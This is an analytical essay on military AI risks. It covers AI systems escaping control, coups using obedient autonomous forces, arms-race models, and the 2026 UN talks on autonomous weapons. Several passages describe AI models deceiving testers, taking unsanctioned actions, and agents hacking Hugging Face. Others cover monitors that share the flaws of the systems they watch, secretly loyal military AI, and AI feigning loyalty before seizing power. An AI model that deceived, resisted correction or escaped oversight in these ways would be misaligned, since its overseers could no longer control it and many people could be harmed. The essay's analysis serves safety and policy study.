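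There is also evidence that developers can reduce the problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more prone to deception than earlier models. An army that has tested one version therefore can't assume the next will be as safe.

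OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found the problem before the public could use the model, which is a good reason to trust careful testing. But OpenAI seems to have decided this on its own, and Jackson argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. A military that relies on suppliers to withhold unsafe models needs every supplier to be equally careful.

### Weapons and isolated networks

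The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that by January 2026 Claude was running on classified networks through partners such as Palantir and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes defence contractors' software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to carry out attacks, and says some of these contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. It adds that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its sensors and commanders includes plans to integrate nuclear command. These developments reduce the number of separate systems between a model and a weapon, though none of them gives a language model authority to fire.

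Many classified networks have no connection to the internet, and a model confined to one could not have reached Hugging Face. Isolation also makes a model harder for spies to steal or hackers to tamper with than it would be in a commercial data centre. But isolation mainly protects systems outside the network from the model. A model that directs drones has to be able to send them orders, so the drones must be connected to the same network, and isolating it does not stop the model from misusing them.

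Monitoring therefore matters as much as isolation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face hack until a week after it happened. The company then monitored its agents more closely and isolated its test environments further. A military may supervise its network much more closely, but a week's delay there would be far more dangerous. American and Israeli forces carried out thousands of strikes in a typical week of the Iran war.

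A military could also use other AI systems to monitor the ones it deploys. Amodei doubts that AI systems can reliably keep one another in check, because companies use similar training methods that may fail in the same way, and many systems may come from a few base models. A second monitor that misses the same problems as the first would add little, just as a second nuclear warning system adds little if it repeats the first one's errors.

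### Secrecy, testing and haste

The third premise is partly wrong, because secrecy doesn't rule out independent testing. The institute that recorded the 19 unsanctioned actions belongs to the British government, and a government can give its testers security clearances. They could then use classified scenarios that no university researcher would see. Also, many military systems are versions of commercial models that outside researchers have already tested and millions of people have used.

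Those earlier tests do not cover changes the military makes, such as new instructions, connections to weapons or the removal of limits on what the model will discuss. Touchent's board-game experiment showed that even a small change in instructions can have a large effect. Secrecy also slows learning across the industry. Other developers could study the Hugging Face incident and check their own systems for the same weakness, but they may never hear of a similar incident on a classified network.

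Nobody has a measurement that shows whether an AI system will behave dangerously, so even testers with full access have to infer this from a limited number of tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* compares AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a treaty banned. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons.

The fourth premise looks stronger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart a large run until August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An army under attack would find it much harder to switch off a useful system for two weeks. Forethought warns in *AI-Enabled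 Coups* (2025) that a government facing an existential threat may see a poorly tested system as the lesser evil. Fear of a rival's progress can create the same pressure in peacetime.

Armed forces have strong reasons to test their weapons, since a faulty one can kill their own troops. Pentagon policy requires realistic tests before most autonomous weapons enter service, although it does not cover software that only gives advice. However, commanders at war get quick feedback about some faults and almost none about others. They soon notice when drones miss, but a system that hits every target and conceals some of its actions could look like a success for months.

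A hypothetical example shows how the loss of outside testing and a rushed schedule combine. Suppose one system in 100 has a dangerous fault, military testers catch 80% of these faults, and outside testers catch 80% of the rest. One system in 2,500 then enters service with a dangerous fault. Without outside testers, the rate rises to one in 500. If war also shortens the military's tests so that they catch only half the faults, the rate rises to one in 200. A government could reverse most of that increase by giving outside testers security clearances, even if it kept the results secret.

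### Systems that need no military access

Sceptics can also accept the first premise but deny that military use makes much difference. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no military role. A much more capable system might break into military networks, manipulate people or have weapons made, so keeping it out of the armed forces would offer little protection. Amodei himself worries about an AI "country of geniuses" that could dominate the world through cyber operations, influence or manufacturing as well as weapons.

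Military access would therefore matter most for systems of intermediate ability. In another invented example, a system that turns against its operators has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe without military access and 20% with it. For a far more capable system, the figures might be 80% and 85%. Access makes the less capable system ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe but only slightly raises the risk from the more capable one. The only good protection against the more capable system is not to build it until people know how to control it.

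Present models fit the intermediate case better, because they exceed their authority but nobody has shown that any of them could take over an army from outside. Limits on military access are therefore more useful now than they will be if AI becomes able to overcome them. These limits also prevent many accidents that are much less serious than a catastrophe.

### The seizure-of-power argument

The second danger does not require a single malfunction.

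1. Someone who wants to seize power by force, or to massacre opponents, needs many people to carry out the orders.
2. Some of them may refuse, and the fear of refusal discourages attempts.
3. Autonomous forces could do the work without those people.
4. A leader who controlled such forces could act with the help of very few others.
5. Autonomous forces therefore make coups and massacres likelier, even if they work perfectly.

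Amodei's January essay makes a similar argument. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a democracy's own people, but accepts that democracies may have legitimate uses for autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder, his main worry about these weapons is too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wants them developed very cautiously and wants "guardrails for everyone", including the governments he hopes will use AI to restrain autocracies.

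Forethought sets out four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey the commander-in-chief above all. Someone at an AI company could give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the state but follow that person when ordered to. An attacker whose cyber tools were far better than anyone else's could hack many of the systems at once. A small group could use AI to design and manufacture its own forces in secret.

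Of the ways to seize power with military AI, a coup by the commander-in-chief needs the least technical skill, and it can begin with a reasonable request. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival leads a government to buy robot soldiers quickly. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state could later use the robots in a coup even if nobody involved in buying them was planning one.

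The third premise is not yet true. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Armies still depend on soldiers and drone pilots, even in Ukraine. But a plotter would not have to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

A coup is not necessarily a catastrophe in the sense used here. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and most did no lasting damage to civilisation as a whole. But Forethought warns that a coup in the country that leads in AI might allow the new rulers to dominate other countries and use AI to stay in power indefinitely. This outcome depends on much stronger assumptions than the danger of a local massacre.

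### A refusal in Moscow

On August 18, 1991, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they announced that they had taken power, and they sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly every armed unit in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, with a large crowd outside.

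The plotters prepared to storm the building with soldiers and Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit. Officers in Alpha refused to take part, and several army commanders held back too. The coup collapsed on August 21. Participants later disagreed about whether Alpha ever received a final order to attack, but the plotters could not count on the unit.

This strongly supports the first two premises. The men at the top had already agreed to the plan, and it failed partly because their subordinates refused to carry it out. If the defence ministry had controlled obedient machines instead of Alpha and the other units, those refusals could not have happened.

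The plotters might still not have ordered the machines to storm the building. Some were reluctant to cause a massacre, and the defence minister eventually ordered the troops out of the city. Automation would not remove a leader's own scruples, but it might weaken them, because nobody would have to order young conscripts to fire on a crowd.

Refusal also fails if leaders can find someone else to carry out the order. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and other troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Refusal works best as a check when leaders need the cooperation of many people who are hard to replace.

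Suppose a coup fails unless all 20 commanders obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If automation reduces the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to 73%. In practice, officers watch one another, so one refusal can encourage others, and nearly everyone may go along with a coup that looks certain to succeed.

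Obedient soldiers carried out most of those 200 coups, which suggests that human refusal is a weak check in many countries. Machines that reliably refused to join a coup could be an improvement there. The argument against automation is strongest in established democracies, where soldiers rarely join coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

### Spreading authority or building machines that refuse

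One of Forethought's two proposals for preserving the check is to spread authority so that no single person can command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or they could require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a veto for judges.

The choice of officials matters. In Moscow in 1991, a rule requiring the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB to agree would have allowed the attack on parliament, because all three supported it. Requiring several officials to agree provides much less protection when the same leader appoints them all and can dismiss them. At least one approval would have to come from a body outside that leader's control, such as a court or the legislature.

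Getting several people to approve an order would take too long when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. A government could instead require several approvals for rarer decisions, such as using autonomous forces inside its own country or changing whose orders those forces follow. Commanders abroad could then act as quickly as before. A leader might still claim that the forces at home were there only for defence, so the rule would need software to enforce it and people outside the leader's control who could check that software.

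Forethought also proposes training military AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup. Threats could be less effective against such a system than against a soldier, and the prospect of promotion would not influence it. But somebody has to decide what the law requires, and in a constitutional crisis the president, parliament and courts may all claim to be acting legally. A leader might also use AI to prepare a convincing legal case for an unlawful order. Military AI of the kind Forethought examined in 2025 followed instructions and left legal judgments to its operators.

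Letting a machine refuse orders could also make loss of control more likely. If its training has gone wrong, it may reject a lawful order or treat an attempt to correct it as illegal. Designers could reduce this risk by letting it refuse to attack but never letting it resist being switched off. But a coup leader could then switch off the machines that refused and retrain them, much as the Chinese army replaced General Xu. The ability to refuse would therefore offer little protection against a coup unless retraining the machines also required independent approval.

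### Human control in the hands of a few

Drones are under close human control if a president personally approves every strike, understands the targets and can stop any attack. That control may prevent a disaster if the drones begin to act against orders, but it would also let the president use them to arrest the legislature.

| Safeguard | Against loss of control | Against seizure of power |
| --- | --- | --- |
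| One leader can halt every weapon | Strong, if the weapons still respond | None if that leader is staging the coup |
| Several independent officials must approve | Some, but slower | Strong |
| Machines refuse unlawful orders | Mixed, because they may also refuse correction | Useful if a coup leader cannot retrain them |
| Several companies supply the systems | Some, unless the systems share faults | Limits any one supplier's secret loyalties |
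| Outside experts inspect the systems | Useful | Useful against secret loyalties, but not against open obedience to one leader |

The ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, show that a master switch can be dangerous in a political crisis, even though it is one of the best protections against a fault that spreads through many weapons. An office that can halt every unit can also disarm the units that would resist a coup. Several offices could each have the power to stop the weapons, but all of them would have to agree before an attack inside the country. This would make it easier to halt a malfunction and harder to begin a coup, but one hostile or mistaken official could disable the country's defences in a war.

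The standard of meaningful human control covers part of this problem, because it requires people to be answerable for the force they use, and a ruler who has overthrown the courts and parliament is answerable to nobody. But rules based on the standard usually concern the commander and operator of a particular weapon, so a military can comply with them for years before anyone notices that one person controls all the weapons.

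The two dangers can also occur together. Forethought points out that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, succeed for a while, and then lose power to them. By then, the leader would have dismissed many of the soldiers and officials who could have noticed the deception or helped stop it.

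## The argument that falling behind is the greater danger

Many people who accept that military AI could escape control, or help a ruler seize power, still want their own country to adopt it. They expect something worse if a hostile state gets ahead. Their argument runs:

1. Rival states will adopt military AI whatever one's own country does.
2. The technology will give the state that uses it best a large military advantage.
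3. Dominance by a hostile or less careful state would be catastrophic.
4. A lead held by a more careful state deters war.
5. The more careful state should therefore adopt military AI quickly and stay ahead, even at some risk.

The US government holds a version of this view. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably do what its operators intend.

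Some people in the AI industry accept part of the argument. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength. They want states to keep up in ordinary military AI but oppose any bid for outright dominance, so they reject much of the argument's conclusion.

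### American and Chinese adoption

China is adopting military AI. In 2020 Xi Jinping set out three steps towards a world-class military by mid-century: modern weapons, then digital networks, then "intelligentization", the use of AI to manage the resulting information and speed up decisions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to support targeting, predict social unrest or detect American ships and submarines.

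Most of the requests had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. They are better evidence of wide experimentation than of forces ready to fight. Some of the wider effort did lead to contracts. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports a separate count of 2,857 AI-related awards over the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations.

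*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals linked to the Chinese military. The review found reports of AI being used for logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. Secrecy may explain some of that difference.

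American adoption looks further along, at least from what is public. US forces have already used Maven in a major war, and Hegseth wants the latest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Yet according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thinks the department has historically used too little AI.

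The first premise is right that China is adopting military AI, but it is harder to show that China would do so at the same pace whatever the United States did. Probasco and colleagues found many requests aimed at particular American strengths, including the navy and satellites, which suggests that American forces influence what China builds. If the United States slowed down, Xi would probably keep his goal but might pursue it somewhat less urgently.

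The Iran war supports the second premise, since Maven greatly reduced the number of people needed to choose targets. But Iran was a much weaker opponent. In Ukraine, where both armies have drones, neither has gained a decisive lead from them, so the advantage may not last once a rival has the technology too.

Some Chinese scholars are as worried about this competition as its Western critics are. Shi Haiming and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that AI-enabled weapons might start an arms race. They added that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would find it easier to intervene abroad, which is close to the argument that wars will become more common if fewer soldiers die in them. Lawfare reported that other experts linked to the Chinese military fear autonomous systems could push a crisis towards "infinite escalation".

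Wang and colleagues, however, found little about escalation in the articles they reviewed. They could not tell whether the military's researchers lack interest, discuss the subject only in classified journals or leave it to civilians. None of these articles is official guidance, so they show that some Chinese experts see the danger but not that commanders will act on it.

### The missile gap

Sam Bresnick, one of the researchers who studied the Chinese requests, told Lawfare's podcast that Americans worry that China is catching up, while people in China worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be widening. The gap cannot be both narrowing and widening, so at least one of these fears is mistaken. In the late 1950s, a similar mistake helped drive a nuclear build-up.

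In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The following August, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

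The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, with the help of new satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the real number was probably smaller.

Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but in March Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union was in fact behind, and many historians count this among its leaders' reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles of its own.

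The mistake about the missile gap was only one cause of the build-up, since Kennedy went ahead after his own defence secretary had doubted the gap. Politicians had already made promises, and the armed services wanted the missiles. Better intelligence about Chinese AI might likewise come too late to stop programmes that already have contractors and supporters in Congress.

It would also be harder to get, because satellite photographs can't show the quality of a targeting program the way they show a missile launcher. When China displayed uncrewed combat units at a parade in September 2025, foreign analysts could count the machines but couldn't tell how well they would find targets while being jammed.

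### Whether the right state's lead is safe

Losing a regional war because the enemy had better AI would be terrible for the losers, but it would not normally be a catastrophe in the sense used here. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also let it neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces and perhaps impose a permanent tyranny. The third premise depends on something close to a strategic monopoly, which would require technology nobody has shown to exist, such as a way to track every submarine in the ocean.

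The premise also depends on people being able to tell which state is more careful. Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers to "test and evaluation" as operational risks and is "blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Chinese military writers worry about AI that invents facts or traps officers in "information cocoons", but China's military may be no more cautious in practice. Democracy does not make an American system less likely to fail, but it is a good reason to care who holds power, and someone can still prefer an American lead for that reason.

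The early nuclear age offers some evidence on the fourth premise, that a lead deters war. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. By 1950 the United States had about 300 warheads and the Soviet Union had five or so, but Stalin still approved North Korea's invasion of South Korea. The American lead may have prevented an attack on Western Europe, though nobody can show that it did.

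A lead can also make a state bolder. Speakers at an event described in NSI's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies* suggested that states may be readier to escalate if they believe they are ahead, and may also act aggressively if they believe they are behind. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that dominance in a new military technology has sometimes led to more small conflicts.

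The fourth premise is most plausible for kinds of lead that don't threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. Better logistics or missile defence around a base could discourage an attack without threatening the rival's survival, but a lead in finding its mobile missiles would threaten its ability to retaliate.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on how much risk haste adds. Suppose that moving faster cuts the chance of catastrophic domination by a rival from 5% to 4%, but raises the chance of a catastrophic accident from 1% to 3%. The total risk would then rise from about 6% to about 7%. With other numbers, it could fall. Hegseth's strategy contains no estimate of either risk.

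### Two versions of the security dilemma

The falling-behind argument treats a rival's adoption as fixed, but each government's choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists show this with payoff tables, in which a higher number means an outcome the government prefers. Each pair of numbers in the two tables below gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

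In the first table, each state gains most by adopting alone:

| | China restrains itself | China adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by adopting and 3 by holding back. If China adopts, the United States gets 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. Adopting is better by one point either way, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore adopt and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

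In the second table, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both:

| | China restrains itself | China adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States adopts** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A government now wants to hold back if the other does and adopt if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare. If the United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China will hold back, restraint is worth 2.2 on average (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) and adoption 2.4 (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2), so it adopts. If inspections raise its confidence to 70%, restraint is worth 3.1 and adoption 2.7, so it holds back. The two choices are worth the same at 50%.

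Checking the other side's conduct therefore matters more in the second table, where reassurance alone can change a government's choice. In the first, an American official who knew that China was holding back would still do better by adopting, so inspections need to be combined with a penalty for cheating. If inspections caught cheating half the time, for instance, the penalty would have to be more than two points to outweigh the one-point gain. The threat of responding in kind can serve as the penalty when the two states expect to deal with each other for years.

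Different uses of AI probably fit different tables. Targeting software seems to fit the first, since an army gains from being the only side to have it. Automated nuclear launch seems closer to the second, because a government that trusts its ability to retaliate gains little from automating and could be destroyed by the other side's accidental launch. The Chinese scholars' fears of escalation suggest that some autonomous weapons fit the second table too.

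Governments can also mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Officials who assume that the other side wants to dominate will see no point in reassuring it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the mistake harder to correct. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, sees a similar danger if China's military comes to rely on AI for command, since outsiders would understand even less about how it makes decisions.

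### Giving up safety for speed

The tables treat adoption as a single choice, but a state can also choose how carefully to adopt. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

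Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en.

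Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
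| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger falls when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more than cutting corners, and it usually rises as more teams join. It is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks.

The race to the bottom disappears when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ is at least en. For two bitter rivals, that threshold is reached when differences in skill matter twice as much as the whole range of precautions. In the other two columns, the danger shrinks towards zero as skill matters more, but does not reach it.

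Some of the model's assumptions also don't hold for military AI. The competition has no finishing line, and a state can see some of what its rival does and respond. In the model, less safety always brings more speed, but an army that skips tests may have to start again if its drones miss their targets.

A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), reaches a different result. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, which is nearly the reverse of the earlier finding that ignorance is safest. The difference probably comes from letting the firms adjust to each other over time. If so, governments that expect to compete for decades have reason to be open with each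 other.

An experiment offers limited evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

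Contrary to the main prediction, people played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In a later analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Despite the paper's title, the effect of falling behind was less certain. It was statistically significant in the full analysis only when Fernández Domingos and Han also accounted for each player's first move. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a state that deploys unsafe military AI endangers other countries too.

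### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think neither a race nor a voluntary halt would work. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the very abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, because China could see it coming and would not wait to find out who controlled the result. Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction:

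1. A state that tries to build superintelligence alone threatens its rivals' survival, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
2. Rivals can discover the project through espionage.
3. They can then disable it, first with covert sabotage, next with open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort with missiles.
4. The builder cannot reliably prevent this. Putting a giant data centre underground would take years longer, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.
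5. A state that expects sabotage will therefore not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the AI powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable takes work. They say states should tell one another how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots. The proposal would restrain the most extreme form of the race while letting armies keep buying drones and targeting software.

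One objection to MAIM is that sabotage is a much milder punishment than nuclear war. Suppose a successful bid for dominance gains 100 units and a sabotaged one loses 20. The bid is worth making unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 83%. If failure instead meant nuclear retaliation and a loss of 10,000 units, a chance of about 1% would be enough to deter the bid. MAIM therefore needs either near-certain sabotage or a credible threat of a harsher punishment, which could itself start a war.

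*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides but doubts that it could halt AI progress permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. Better security could therefore undermine deterrence, even though it also keeps AI models away from terrorists.

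Timing is another difficulty. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable explosion, but a government would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded, relying on spies' estimates of its progress. An error like the missile gap could lead it to attack a project that was years from superintelligence or was never a bid for dominance. If the project's data centre also served the other side's armed forces, their commanders might mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.

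## International and national rules on human control

Agreed rules are a less dangerous way to restrain a rival than sabotage, if each side can trust the other to follow them. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and several have made separate promises about nuclear weapons. The laws of war already apply to weapons that use AI, but governments have not yet agreed on any binding international rules specifically for these weapons.

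### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many governments favour a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons that armies cannot control or use lawfully, and regulate the rest. The UN expert group's draft *Rolling text* (December 18, 2025) shows how this could work.

The first tier prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the laws of war for some other reason. It also prohibits any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the users cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require. For all other autonomous weapons, the second tier calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should, among other things:

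- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own;
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during use;
- make sure people can switch it off in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keep it under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.

Under these rules, an army could probably let drones spend an hour searching a stretch of open sea for enemy radars, attack at most five of them, and then crash into the water. Releasing the same drones over a city for a month would probably break the first-tier ban, because nobody could predict what they would hit.

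The draft's first tier adds little to existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Most of the new detail is in the second tier, which mostly uses "should". Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, still called the combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework.

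The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) considered a later draft, from July, a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC had already recommended, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object before the weapon reaches it than a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the afternoon.

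### What the United States and Russia removed

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting. They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate predictably and reliably, and another that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. The final report also dropped references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators work out why a weapon attacked and who was responsible.

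The provision on reviewing targets came closest to covering decision-support software such as Maven. It might not have prevented the Minab school strike, but it would have established that a person must check targets.

Human Rights Watch also objected that the final report refers only to the laws of war, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that human rights law also applies to these weapons. The difference matters most when a government uses force against its own people outside a war, for example by sending autonomous weapons against protesters. The report's rules might not cover such an attack, though human rights law would still apply.

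According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued at a preparatory meeting the following week that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Just Security's *What to Watch for at This Week’s Pivotal International Meeting*, by a former member of the US delegation, explains that the United States opposes "meaningful human control" as a legal requirement partly because states understand the phrase differently.

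The criticism of the phrase is fair, but it does not explain why the United States would remove a requirement for reliable weapons. The Pentagon's directive already requires realistic testing. A government can demand reliability from its own weapons and still refuse a treaty obligation without contradicting itself, because a treaty would give other governments grounds to accuse it of a breach. Refusing protects its freedom of action but makes its promises less reassuring to rivals.

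The group made progress on its definition. On the last day, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do rather than what its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore falls under the definition even if its operators usually approve each attack.

### The Geneva decision of November 21

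The treaty's 128 parties then had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

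The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on November 21, the last night of the talks, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

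The parties have therefore agreed to draft rules within two years without deciding whether the rules will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it pessimistically. Campaigners said the mandate was watered down. The mandate goes further than the expert group's previous one, which was to formulate "elements" of an instrument, but Russia and the United States can still block the result.

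States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, in the UN General Assembly or a separate process that does not require consensus. Supporters of a landmine ban used a separate process in the 1990s. Most countries joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might save many civilians, but it would do little to prevent a clash between American and Chinese ships unless both countries joined.

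### Promises about nuclear weapons

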